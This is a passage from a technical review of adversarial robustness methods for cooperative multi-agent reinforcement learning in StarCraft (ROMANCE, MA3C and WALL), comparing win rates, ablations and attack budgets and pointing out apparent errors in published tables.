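| 1c3s5z (6) | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

ROMANCE had the highest average on every map. Its lead over plain QMIX, the random-attack team and RARL was statistically significant on all six maps, and its lead over RAP was significant on four. Yuan and colleagues used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of individual runs. With five runs per method, the usual two-sided version reaches the 5% level only if at least 23 of the 25 pairings of runs favour the same method. They do not name the two maps where ROMANCE's lead over RAP was not significant. One is almost certainly 8m, where the gap was under two points. The other is probably MMM, where the margins were ±11.5 for ROMANCE and ±15.5 for RAP.

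Training against a single attacker worked on 3m, where RARL did slightly better than RAP. It failed on 1c3s5z, where the RARL team won no more often than plain QMIX. On 1c3s5z and MMM, RARL did worse than the team trained against random attacks. Both maps have several types of unit, which Yuan and colleagues suggest makes it easier for a team to overfit to one attacker. These maps also have the two largest teams, so the smaller number of battles may have hurt RARL too.

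On MMM, Yuan and colleagues also looked at how the teams behaved under attack. When an attacker led a Marauder away early in the battle, the ROMANCE team fell back and waited for it to rejoin. Later, when an attack on the Medivac left some badly wounded Marines without healing, healthy units moved to the front to shield them until the Medivac could reach them. Plain QMIX did neither. These are selected scenes, so they don't show how often the ROMANCE team behaves this way.

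The methods were much closer in the other two tests. These are averages over the six maps:

| Test | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 96 | 87 | 94 | 96 |
| Random attack | 75 | 76 | 69 | 80 | 83 |
| EGA attackers | 32 | 53 | 58 | 70 | 83 |

ROMANCE's training did not reduce the team's ordinary skill, whereas RARL's did. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline under RARL to the pessimism that comes from preparing the team for the worst case. ROMANCE's lead over RAP was significant on only one map of six under random attack and on only one without attack, so the strongest evidence for the diversity term and the archive comes from the EGA test.

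### More attacks than the team trained for

Yuan and colleagues trained teams on 2s3z with a budget of 8 and then let the EGA attackers strike between 6 and 14 times. The table gives win rates for some of these budgets:

| Test budget | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 89.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 38.0 | 42.5 | 66.7 |
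| 12 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 25.9 | 25.8 | 48.6 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 41.5 |

ROMANCE degrades more slowly than the others. Its lead over RAP grows from 8 points at a budget of 6 to 24 at a budget of 10, and at 14 it wins three times as often as RAP. But each extra attack between 8 and 12 lowers its win rate by about eight points, and at a budget of 12, four attacks more than it trained for, it loses half of its battles. RAP's advantage over RARL has disappeared by then, so any benefit of a plain population on this map does not carry over to much heavier attack.

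If the attackers trained with a budget of 8, their networks had never received a higher number of remaining attacks as input, so the attackers too may have performed badly with larger budgets. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the attackers for each budget.

### Budget, population size and archive size

Yuan and colleagues also varied ROMANCE's settings on 2s3z, one at a time. The table gives win rates against EGA attackers for each setting. The middle row is the standard version, with a training budget of 8, four attackers at a time and an archive of 15.

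| Training budget | Win rate | Attackers at a time | Win rate | Archive size | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.6 ± 5.6 | 2 | 66.2 ± 9.4 | 11 | 71.2 ± 12.1 |
| 7 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 3 | 68.8 ± 12.9 | 13 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| 8 | 81.6 ± 0.8 | 4 | 81.6 ± 0.8 | 15 | 81.6 ± 0.8 |
| 9 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 5 | 79.2 ± 5.3 | 17 | 83.6 ± 3.0 |
| 10 | 80.1 ± 2.0 | 6 | 80.9 ± 1.3 | 19 | 78.8 ± 7.4 |

Training against too few attacks per battle does more harm than training against too many. A team trained against six attacks had a win rate ten points lower than the standard version's, while one trained against ten lost only a point or two. Yuan and colleagues warn that strong attackers can make a team conservative, but there is little sign of this with up to ten attacks, and these teams also won about 98% of their battles without an attacker. At least on this map, the results favor erring on the high side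 when the right number of attacks is uncertain.

Population size mattered most. With two attackers at a time, ROMANCE had a win rate of 66.2%, barely more than RAP's 64.1%, even though it still had the diversity term and an archive of 15. Its win rate was not much higher with three attackers, jumped by 13 points with four, and stayed level up to six.

Two attackers were enough in the guarding game if they went for different members, but ROMANCE needed four. This may be partly because a team that faced two attackers learned from half as many battles as one that faced four, if the number of updates stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues' pseudocode lets the amount of training grow with the population, which would hide the kind of decline that Vinitsky and colleagues saw in larger populations when they held total training constant. Yuan and colleagues do not report a test with equal numbers of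 battles, which would separate the effect of more attackers from the effect of more training.

The archive results are less clear. Win rates rose with the archive's size up to 17 and then fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a small archive holds too little variety and a large one makes it harder to select strong attackers. That is plausible, but the differences among sizes 13 to 19 are mostly within the margins. The archive of 11 had by far the widest margin of the five, so some of its runs went much worse than others. Even the smallest archive held almost three times as many attackers as the team faced at once, so the experiment doesn't show how the team would have done without an archive.

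### The diversity weight

Yuan and colleagues varied the diversity weight α on 3s_vs_3z. The team did worse with α at 0 or 0.01 than at 0.1 or above, where the exact value made little difference. The archive still operates at α = 0, so it alone does not account for ROMANCE's full result on this map.

The experiment shows no sign that a large α makes attackers choose victims not worth attacking. But this problem is less likely to appear on 3s_vs_3z, where the team consists of three identical Stalkers and picking the "wrong" one weakens an attack only slightly. On MMM, avoiding the only Medivac for the sake of diversity may weaken an attack much more. Yuan and colleagues think that selection and the archive's rules keep quality and diversity in balance when α is somewhat too large.

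ROMANCE also raised the win rate on 2s3z when it used VDN or QPLEX instead of QMIX. QPLEX is a value-decomposition method that can represent more kinds of joint value than QMIX. The benefit is therefore not limited to QMIX, although all three methods build the joint value from individual ones and provide a Qᵢ for the attacker to minimise.

### Do evolution and the sparse-attack term make better attackers?

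Yuan and colleagues then compared attackers by how far they reduced a team's return and win rate. Besides EGA, they tested EGA without the penalty for attacking, a population that started from random weights without the evolutionary procedure, a single attacker from alternating training, and random attacks. EGA was the most effective attacker on all six maps. Removing the penalty made it less effective, which supports the idea that an attacker learns better when something stops it from using up its attack budget at once. On two maps they also plotted the timing of the attacks, which with the penalty were spread over the battle instead of bunched at the start.

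The ordinary population beat the single attacker and the random attacks, but by less than the researchers had expected. This may be because most of its members cluster in a few places in a plot of the attackers' behaviour on 3m, while EGA's attackers are spread widely. Random starting weights therefore produced little variety here, as expected from the guarding game.

The comparison somewhat favours the populations. Yuan and colleagues scored each run of a method that produces several attackers by the average of its five best, but a run of alternating training produces only one. Picking the best five from a larger group raises the average even if the typical attacker is no stronger. It is also unclear how much of EGA's advantage over the ordinary population comes from the archive and how much from the diversity term, because the ordinary population has neither.

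### Cycling and the learning curves

Yuan and colleagues plotted each team's win rate over the 800 generations, always against the same unseen attackers. As with RADAR's fixed test groups, unchanging opponents make cycling easier to detect. They report that on each map ROMANCE learned faster or reached a higher final win rate than the other methods. They don't discuss whether any team's win rate repeatedly fell and recovered.

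Even a flat learning curve would not rule out cycling, because each point is an average over several attackers. In the guarding game, if the team is tested equally often against the left and right attackers, a team that guards left wins 90% of games against the left attacker and 30% against the right, for an average of 60%. If it switches to guarding right, the two win rates swap and the average is still 60%. The team could switch back and forth for all 800 generations while its learning curve stayed at 60%. Averaging over five training runs hides even more, since one run may be at its best when another is at its worst.

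Plotting the win rate against each test attacker separately would solve this. Another solution would be to save the attackers from, say, every fiftieth generation and test the final team against all of them. This would also show whether the archive prevents forgetting. Yuan and colleagues don't report either analysis.

The spread between runs gives an indirect hint about whether ROMANCE reduces cycling. When a method cycles, its final strategy depends on when training stops, so its runs should differ a lot. On 2s3z, the margin against EGA attackers was ±11.9 for RAP and ±11.8 for RARL, but only ±0.8 for ROMANCE. This could be because ROMANCE damped the cycles or because some RAP and RARL runs learned badly. ROMANCE's margin was also not small on every map, since on MMM it was ±11.5.

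### What the EGA test leaves out

Yuan and colleagues describe the EGA attackers as out-of-distribution for all the methods, since no team had trained against them. This is true of the ROMANCE team only in a narrow sense, because its training and test attackers came from the same procedure with different random seeds. The RAP team trained against the more clustered attackers of an ordinary population and was then tested against ROMANCE's. The experiment doesn't include a test of ROMANCE against attackers from RAP's runs.

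The averages suggest that the test may be too easy for ROMANCE. Its team won 83% of battles against both EGA attackers and random attacks, while plain QMIX won 75% against random attacks and 32% against EGA attackers. On 3m and 8m, the ROMANCE team lost more battles to random attacks than to the learned ones. Either the team has no serious weakness left, or the EGA attackers learned to exploit weaknesses that other teams have. Training an attacker from scratch against the finished ROMANCE team, as Dong and colleagues did against their frozen robots, would help decide between the two. The code release includes finished ROMANCE teams for 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z, so other researchers could try this without repeating the training.

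All the learned attackers in these experiments, in both training and testing, also attack one agent at a time and use ROMANCE's rule for choosing the forced action. The rule relies on the tested team's own value estimates, so the same attacker forces different actions on different teams, and a team that wrongly rates a harmless action as its worst suffers less. In a 2026 paper on attacks that break up cooperation, Lee and colleagues found that such forced actions often just make units on 8m and MMM move back and forth, which they attribute to QMIX's unreliable estimates for actions it rarely chooses. An attack that instead minimised an agent's influence on its teammates made units retreat consistently. They report that teams trained only against value-based attacks, which include ROMANCE's, struggled against it. This test again used attackers from the testers' own method, though most of the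 older methods also did much worse with one or two units missing.

Lee and colleagues repeated the EGA test in 2025 and also found ROMANCE ahead of RAP. They trained all the methods for the same number of steps on the same six maps, and ROMANCE led on every one. Its average lead was 6 points (87.5% against 81.5%), compared with 13 in the original experiments, and the lead almost vanished when several agents were attacked in quick succession.

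## MA3C: a population of attackers on the messages between agents

ROMANCE's attackers override an agent's actions. An intruder who cannot do that may still be able to alter the messages the agent sends to its teammates. Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a model to generate malicious messages and defended teams by reconstructing the original messages. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on ROMANCE, then applied the population approach to message attacks in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*. Their method, MA3C, uses the same alternating loop as ROMANCE and a similar store of varied attackers. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

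### A separate perturbation for every channel

In this setting, agent i chooses its action from its history τᵢ and the messages it receives. Let mᵢⱼ be the message from agent j to agent i, a list of d numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation to it:

m̂ᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ + ξᵢⱼ

Agent i then acts on m̂ᵢⱼ, and the game carries out whatever action it chooses. The attacker's reward is −R, as before.

A team of N agents has N(N − 1) channels, one from each agent to each other agent. Yuan and colleagues want the attacker to reach all of them, because some channels matter far more than others. In one of their StarCraft tasks, an Overseer, a scouting unit, starts near the enemy, and two Roaches have to find their way there. The Overseer's messages are the ones worth falsifying, and an attacker limited to channels picked in advance might miss them. The researchers also want a different perturbation on each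 channel, because agents process messages differently and a change that misleads one receiver may not affect another.

This makes the attacker's output very large. With ten numbers per message, an attacker on a team of three chooses 60 numbers at every step, and an attacker on a team of eleven chooses 1,100. Cooperative reinforcement learning already handles joint actions that are too large for one learner by dividing them among several agents, so MA3C builds the attacker out of N *virtual agents*. Virtual agent i sees only what agent i observes, and perturbs only the N − 1 messages that agent i sends. With eleven agents, each virtual agent chooses 100 numbers.

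The virtual agents all receive −R, so they form a cooperative team that tries to break the other team's coordination. Any cooperative algorithm that handles continuous actions can train them. MA3C uses a multi-agent version of TD3, an actor-critic method. A central critic, used only during training, estimates the value Q(s, ξ₁, …, ξ_N) of all the perturbations together, and each virtual agent shifts its own output in the direction that raises this estimate.

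To check that dividing the attacker helps, Yuan and colleagues trained attackers against teams that had finished training on two tasks, with at most 500,000 samples each. The virtual agents did more damage than a single TD3 attacker that chose every perturbation, and both did far more than random noise. However, both tasks have teams of three, with only six channels. The reason for dividing the attacker is that the number of channels grows quickly with team size, so their eleven-agent task would have been a better test.

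### A limit on size instead of number

MA3C limits how far a message may move:

‖m̂ − m‖₁ = ε

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers in the message. With ε = 2, an attacker can raise one number by 2 or shift four numbers by 0.5 each. Yuan and colleagues set ε by hand for each task, from 1 to 25. In the Hallway tasks a message is a single number, so this rule would only let the attacker add or subtract exactly ε. For those tasks, they allow any change up to ε instead. This exception suggests that the limit applies to each message separately.

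ROMANCE's budget K limits how often an attacker may act, but not how harmful each forced action can be. MA3C's attacker must alter every message at every step by a fixed amount, because the constraint is an equality. MA3C's attackers therefore never learn when to attack, which was most of what ROMANCE's attackers had to learn. Yuan and colleagues set out to cover perturbations of different degrees on different channels, but under this rule every message changes by the same total amount, and only the direction varies.

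The size limit is also looser than it looks. On the Overseer task ε is 10, while SMAC scales each observed quantity by its maximum value. The limit alone would therefore let an attacker change a single number by 10, pushing it so far outside its normal range that the receiver could catch it with a simple check.

According to *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a message attack is easier to detect when it makes larger changes, alters more messages at a step, or occurs more often. MA3C limits only the size of the changes.

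### Telling attackers apart by what they do to the team

ROMANCE measures diversity by comparing the attackers' choices of whom to attack and when. This works because each attacker has only a few options at each step. Message attackers instead choose long lists of numbers, and how much two lists differ is a poor guide to how much their effects differ. Two attackers may change different parts of the Overseer's message and still send the Roaches to the same empty corner, while a tiny difference between two perturbations may change which way a Roach turns.

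MA3C compares the behaviour of the attacked team instead:

1. The team plays ten episodes against attacker j, and MA3C records the sequence of states in each. These sequences are the team's *trajectories*.
2. An encoder, a small transformer network, turns each trajectory into a vector. The average of the ten vectors is zⱼ, which serves as the attacker's identity.
3. A decoder receives zⱼ and the state at one step, and predicts the state at the next step.
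4. Both networks learn to reduce the squared error of these predictions.

The distance between zᵢ and zⱼ then measures how different two attackers are. The prediction task forces the vectors to encode how the attackers' effects differ. From the same state, the Roaches may advance under one attacker and wander off under another. The decoder gets the same state in both cases, so it can predict both outcomes correctly only if zⱼ differs between the two attackers.

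The measure ignores differences that have no effect, which is its main advantage over comparing outputs. But if the team has learned to withstand two quite different attacks, it behaves normally under both, and their vectors are close together. MA3C may then discard one of the attacks as a duplicate, although the team could later forget how to handle it. Because agents in several of the tasks start at random positions, two sets of ten episodes against the same attacker will also give somewhat different vectors.

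Yuan and colleagues also tested a simpler encoder on the two Gold Panner tasks described below, replacing the transformer with a network that processes each state separately and averages the results. The success rate under attack fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the smaller task and from 0.76 to 0.70 on the larger one. Without any diversity mechanism, the rates were 0.68 and 0.71, so on the larger task the simpler encoder was no better than having no diversity mechanism.

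### One update of the population

The population holds 20 attackers. An update works like this:

1. MA3C picks a quarter of them, five attackers, at random.
2. Each of the five trains against the frozen team on 10,000 samples, which produces five new attackers.
3. MA3C finds the member of the population closest to each new attacker.
4. If the distance is above 0.25, the new attacker joins and the oldest member leaves. Otherwise, whichever of the two does more damage stays.

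When two attackers are similar, ROMANCE keeps one at random, whereas MA3C keeps the stronger one. MA3C also has no diversity term in the attackers' training and uses diversity only to decide which attackers to keep. As in ROMANCE, however, a newcomer that is different enough replaces the oldest attacker, even if the newcomer is weaker.

After ten such updates, MA3C freezes the population and trains the team. For each episode, it draws one of the 20 attackers uniformly at random, as RAP does. The two phases alternate 6 to 30 times, depending on the task.

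Between phases of team training, MA3C updates the population ten times with five new attackers each time, which makes 50 candidates for 20 places. If most of them pass the distance test, no attacker stays long enough to face the team twice. If most fail, they are compared with their nearest neighbours on damage to the current team, which favours the new attackers because they have just trained against that team. Either way, the population probably consists mainly of recent attackers, so it protects less against forgetting, and hence against cycling, than its size suggests.

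The threshold matters, and 0.25 worked best on the smaller Gold Panner task. Yuan and colleagues say that a threshold that is too large makes the method neglect attack ability. The update rule implies the opposite, since with a large threshold nearly every new attacker has to do more damage to enter the population. Population size made little difference on this task, and five attackers were enough.

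### Results under attack

The experiments cover tasks in which agents need to communicate:

- In *Hallway*, agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. One version has two corridors and the other three.
- The two *StarCraft* tasks are the Overseer with two Roaches against four Reapers, and an Overseer with ten Banelings against one Roach.
- In *Gold Panner*, which the MA3C paper introduced, three agents on a grid must gather at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at first. The grid has four or nine regions.
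- In *Traffic Junction*, vehicles follow fixed routes across a road network.

In the first three kinds of task, the agents used Full-Comm, in which each agent broadcasts its own observation. Yuan and colleagues compared MA3C with five other ways of preparing a team. One trained the team without attacks, and another trained it with random noise. A third trained it against one learned attacker, strengthened by a pool of its own past versions. The fourth, adapted from RAP, used a population of attackers without MA3C's diversity mechanism. The fifth, AME, uses no learned attackers and combines the decisions an agent would make from different subsets of its messages.

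The test attackers came from a separate run of MA3C's own procedure. The testers divided that run into five stages and took four attackers at random from each. The table gives the success rate averaged over these 20 attackers and five training runs:

| Task | No attacks | Random noise | AME | One attacker and its past versions | Population without diversity | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
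| Hallway, three corridors | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Overseer and 2 Roaches | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Overseer and 10 Banelings | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

MA3C was best or tied for best on every task. Its training only slightly reduced performance without attacks. On Hallway, its success rates without attacks were 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 1.00 for the team trained without attackers.

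The Baneling task provides little evidence about any of the methods, because even the undefended team fell only from 0.63 to 0.57. Messages may hardly matter in this task. A team trained without communication would have shown whether they do, but the comparison does not include one. Baneling is also the only task in the table with more than three agents.

Yuan and colleagues take the results as evidence that a population beats a single attacker. Their table supports this only for the population with the diversity mechanism. The plain population beat the single attacker clearly on the Roach task and less clearly on the longer Hallway, but did worse on three tasks. On both Gold Panner tasks, the single attacker with its past versions matched MA3C exactly, in both the average and the spread between runs, which could be a copying error. If the figures are right, training against one attacker's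 past versions helped the team there as much as training against a varied population.

Training against the single attacker also took much less time. On the smaller Gold Panner task, MA3C trained for just over five days, the single attacker for about 30 hours, and Full-Comm without attackers for about nine hours. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, raise overhead as a general objection to training against attackers on the channels, and redesign the message format to resist noise instead. They include overhead at deployment, but a team trained with MA3C needs no attackers after training.

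The table's comparison is unfair to AME, which assumes that an attacker reaches no more than half of the messages. When only some of the channels were attacked, AME's win rate on the Roach task rose from 0.39 to 0.60, still well below MA3C's 0.81. On Gold Panner, AME failed even without attacks, probably because it leaves out some messages and can drop the one that gives the gold's position.

MA3C also performed best with two other communication methods, NDQ on the Roach task and TarMAC on Traffic Junction. NDQ keeps messages short and informative, and TarMAC lets receivers weight messages by relevance.

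### Larger perturbations, and attackers that choose

Real attackers may not stay within the ε used in training. On the Roach task, Yuan and colleagues trained with ε = 10 and tested with values from 5 to 80. Every method got worse as ε grew, but MA3C kept the highest win rate throughout. They also continued training under much larger perturbations, raising ε from 1 to 5 on the longer Hallway task and from 2 to 15 on the smaller Gold Panner task. Teams first trained with MA3C adapted better than teams that started from scratch or were first trained without attacks.

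These test attackers still came from MA3C's own procedure, as ROMANCE's did in its tests, and they may likewise have been too similar to the attackers the team trained against. On the longer Hallway, the MA3C team succeeded in 98% of episodes against learned attackers but only 79% against random noise. Averaging over 20 attackers, some from early in training, can also hide one that does great damage. The paper doesn't report results against the worst of the 20 or against an attacker trained from scratch against a finished MA3C team.

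Standen and colleagues built a different kind of attacker, which uses knowledge of the team's networks to alter only some of the messages reaching a single agent. It computes how strongly the agent's decision depends on each message, then perturbs the most influential ones at the most sensitive moments. One version pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst, the same action that ROMANCE's attackers force directly. In almost all their tests, choosing messages this way did about as much damage as choosing them at random, or more, although the full set of techniques improved attacks in only half of 30 scenarios. MA3C's teams trained against constant interference on every channel. Whether that prepares them for an attacker that alters only a few messages at well-chosen moments is an open question.

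## WALL: attacking one agent and then those that help it

ROMANCE's attackers force the actions of one agent at a time, so a team trained against them learns to cover for a single victim. On MMM, for example, the team fell back and waited when an attacker led a Marauder away. That defence depends on the teammates who help the victim, and in 2025 Lee and colleagues designed an attack that targets one agent and then the teammates who help it. They named it the *Wolfpack* attack, after the way wolves hunt. They train teams against it with *WALL*, short for Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning).

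A Wolfpack attack lasts four steps. At the first step, the attacker picks one agent at random and forces its action. For the next three steps, it forces the actions of m of that agent's teammates, the *follow-up victims*, and no longer attacks the first victim. An episode contains at most K_WP such attacks. On all six maps, m equals half the first victim's teammates, rounded down. This gives one follow-up victim on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, two on 2s3z, three on 8m, and four on 1c3s5z and MMM.

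The attack forces the victim to take the action that lowers the joint value Q_tot most while the other agents' choices stay fixed. With QMIX and VDN, this is the action with the lowest individual value for the victim, which is also the action ROMANCE forces. With QPLEX, the two actions can differ because the weight of an agent's value depends on the joint action. QPLEX guarantees only that the individual and joint values have the same best action, so their worst actions may differ.

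### Finding the agents that would help

The attacker chooses the follow-up victims from the team's own value function:

1. It computes how much the first forced action costs the team, ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, â).
2. It works out how one learning step to win back this loss would change each teammate's values, with step size η:

   Q̃ⱼ = Qⱼ − η · ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Qⱼ

3. It turns the old and new values of each teammate into probabilities and measures the shift between them:

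   shift(j) = D_KL( softmax(Qⱼ) ‖ softmax(Q̃ⱼ) )

4. It selects the m teammates with the largest shift.

The softmax gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Qⱼ), so a small change in the values produces a small change in the probabilities. Without it, an agent always takes its highest-rated action, and most changes in value would not affect what it does. Lee and colleagues reason that the teammates whose behaviour would change most are the ones about to respond to the attack.

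The formula measures something slightly different. Q_tot depends on teammate j only through the value of the action j has chosen, so the learning step raises that one value and leaves j's other values alone. The increase is b = ηwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight that the mixing network gives to agent j in the current state. If the softmax gives the chosen action probability p, the shift works out as ln(1 − p + p·eᵇ) − pb. With η = 1, to make the numbers easy to see, three teammates might compare like this:

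| Teammate | Weight in Q_tot | Probability of its chosen action | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 0.120 |
| B | 1.0 | 95% | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 50% | 0.005 |

The rule favours teammates that strongly affect the joint value at that moment and whose best actions are nearly tied in value. A Medivac next to a wounded unit may well meet both criteria, but so may a unit unconnected to the victim. Under VDN every weight is 1, so only the second criterion affects the selection.

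This reading treats Q_tot(s, a) as a fixed target, which fits the stated purpose of raising the joint value again. If the derivative covered both terms of ΔQ_tot, their contributions would cancel under VDN and the rule could not rank the teammates.

In one battle on MMM, the attacker forced one unit to walk into enemy fire. The rule then correctly selected the units that were helping it: one healing it, one shielding it and two shooting at its attackers. A simpler rule, which selects the four units whose observations are closest to the victim's, missed the healer and the shielding unit, and those two saved the victim. Lee and colleagues chose this battle as an illustration, so it does not show how often the rule succeeds.

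### Choosing the moment

A Wolfpack attack does most damage when the team can least afford it. The measure of damage is the loss of joint value, summed over the four steps of an attack that starts at time t:

ΔQ_WP(t) = ΔQ_tot(t) + ΔQ_tot(t+1) + ΔQ_tot(t+2) + ΔQ_tot(t+3)

Computing this for every starting step would require playing out an attack from each one. Lee and colleagues instead train a *planner*, a transformer network that learns from stored battles to predict the next states and observations. At each step, the planner estimates the damage of an attack now and at each of the following 19 steps. A softmax over the 20 estimates, each divided by a temperature T, gives the probability of attacking now.

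If all 20 starting steps look equally damaging, the chance of attacking now is 5%. If the present step is instead worth 1 more than any of the others, the chance rises to 13% with T = 1, 28% with T = 0.5 and 99.9% with T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature T therefore concentrates the attacks on the steps that look most critical.

Planning at every step is slow, so a second network learns to predict the damage directly and replaces the planner during evaluation. Lee and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but note that a simpler recurrent network could do the same job.

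### An attacker without a policy of its own

The Wolfpack attacker picks its first victim at random. Its planner learns to predict battles, and the rest of the attack follows from the team's value function, so it changes as soon as the team's values do. No part of the attacker learns from the team's failures, so WALL has no attacker population, archive or alternating training. In each iteration, the team plays under attack and learns from the battles with QMIX or a similar method, and the planner trains on the same data.

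The guarding game cycled because the attacker always responded to the latest version of the team. Choosing the first victim at random works against this. If attacks start at every agent equally often, the team gains nothing by guarding one agent at the expense of the rest, just as an even mix of left and right attacks made the team spread out in the guarding game.

The most informative ablation supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues trained teams on 8m and MMM against a version of the attack that began with the agent whose forced action lowers Q_tot most. These teams were less robust than teams that faced a random first victim, even though the targeted version was, if anything, slightly more damaging on MMM. They attribute this to the greater variety of attacks when the first victim is random. They did not check whether the teams trained against the targeted version cycled.

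They tested the other parts of the attack on the same two maps. Each of these changes made the trained team less robust against the standard Wolfpack attack:

- choosing the follow-up victims by closeness instead of by the shift in their values
- starting attacks at random steps instead of using the planner
- choosing both the follow-up victims and the steps at random
- setting the temperature well below or well above 0.5.

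The temperature results again favour a compromise between strong and varied attacks. At very low temperatures, the team faced attacks at only a few moments in training and coped badly with attacks at other times. At very high temperatures, the attacks often came when they did little harm.

The theoretical argument for WALL is less rigorous. Lee and colleagues describe Wolfpack as a special case of ROMANCE's model, in which the attacker's choices depend only on the state, the team's chosen actions and the remaining budget. But during the three follow-up steps, they also depend on which teammates the attacker selected earlier. Adding that selection to the state would repair the argument for a fixed attacker, but WALL's attacker changes with every update of the team.

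### Win rates under four kinds of attack

Lee and colleagues compared WALL with the five teams from the ROMANCE experiments, ROMANCE's own included, and with ERNIE, a method that penalises a policy when small changes to its observations change its decisions a lot. They trained every method with five random seeds on each map. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over six SMAC maps, for teams built on QMIX:

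| Team | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL lost almost no performance without attacks and had the highest average in every column. It also beat ROMANCE on all six maps against EGA, the attackers that ROMANCE's procedure produces. WALL's training against coordinated attacks therefore carried over to attacks on single agents, but ROMANCE's training did not carry over to coordinated attacks.

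Training against ROMANCE's diverse attackers gave the team a clear advantage over random-attack training when the test attackers hit one agent at a time (87.5% against 76.9%). In the Wolfpack column, where several agents come under attack in quick succession, the team trained only on random attacks did slightly better (63.5% against 59.1%). ROMANCE's attackers differ in whom they attack and when, but none of them attacks a victim's helpers, so more variety of the same kind would not have exposed the team to attacks on helpers.

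The averages combine very different results across maps. ROMANCE beat random-attack training on 2s3z, 3s_vs_3z and 1c3s5z, but trailed it by 23 points on 3m, 12 on 8m and 15 on MMM. The random-attack runs had a standard deviation of about 30 points on 3m and on MMM. The results therefore support the claim that ROMANCE had no reliable advantage here, but they don't show that it was worse.

Repeating the experiment with VDN and QPLEX leads to the same conclusion. The table gives average win rates under Wolfpack attack:

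| Team trained against | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.4 | 44.1 | 33.1 |
| Random attacks | 63.5 | 61.5 | 53.2 |
| RAP's population | 58.5 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| ROMANCE's population | 59.1 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 93.4 | 91.0 | 92.6 |

The order of the three middle rows changes from column to column, while WALL stays about 30 points ahead. With QPLEX, RAP did slightly better than ROMANCE against EGA attackers (87.6% versus 86.4%).

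The QPLEX figures given here for RAP and ROMANCE are averages recalculated from the six map results. The published averages under Wolfpack, 56.3% and 50.8%, match the averages without 3s_vs_3z, the easiest map. The VDN results contain another error. They list RAP's win rate on 3m without attacks as 96.8% with a standard deviation of 48.4 points, which is impossible for a number that cannot exceed 100%. Neither error changes the overall picture, but both are reasons to rely mainly on the QMIX results.

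### Two ways of counting a budget

In these tests, Lee and colleagues gave random attacks, EGA and Wolfpack the same budget K. Their K limits the number of attacked steps, whereas ROMANCE's limits the number of forced actions. One Wolfpack attack on 8m takes four steps, so it uses four units of Lee and colleagues' budget. It forces one action at the first step and up to three at each of the next three, so it would use up to ten units of ROMANCE's budget.

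The next table converts the budgets into the largest number of forced actions per battle. The ROMANCE column uses the training budgets that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023:

| Map | EGA test | Wolfpack test | ROMANCE training | WALL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 8 | 21 |
| 8m | 4 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 6 | 52 |
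| MMM | 8 | 26 | 8 | 52 |

On the two largest maps, the Wolfpack test allowed more than three times as many forced actions as the EGA test. The gap was even larger in training, where a WALL team on MMM practised against up to 52 forced actions per battle, compared with eight for a ROMANCE team with the published settings.

The appendix lists training budgets for WALL but not for the other methods. Lee and colleagues state only that the other methods use their authors' methods and parameters, so the published ROMANCE budgets are the best guess. The appendix also swaps the test budgets of 3m and 3s_vs_3z compared with the main results. The main results match ROMANCE's budgets of 4 and 8, so the appendix is probably wrong.

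WALL's lead could therefore come from the pattern of its attacks or just from their number. The two three-unit maps help to separate these, because with a single follow-up victim the Wolfpack attacker forces no more actions than EGA:

| Map and team | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| 3m, plain QMIX | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| 3m, ROMANCE | 85.8 | 34.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z, plain QMIX | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 3s_vs_3z, ROMANCE | 91.0 | 98.6 |

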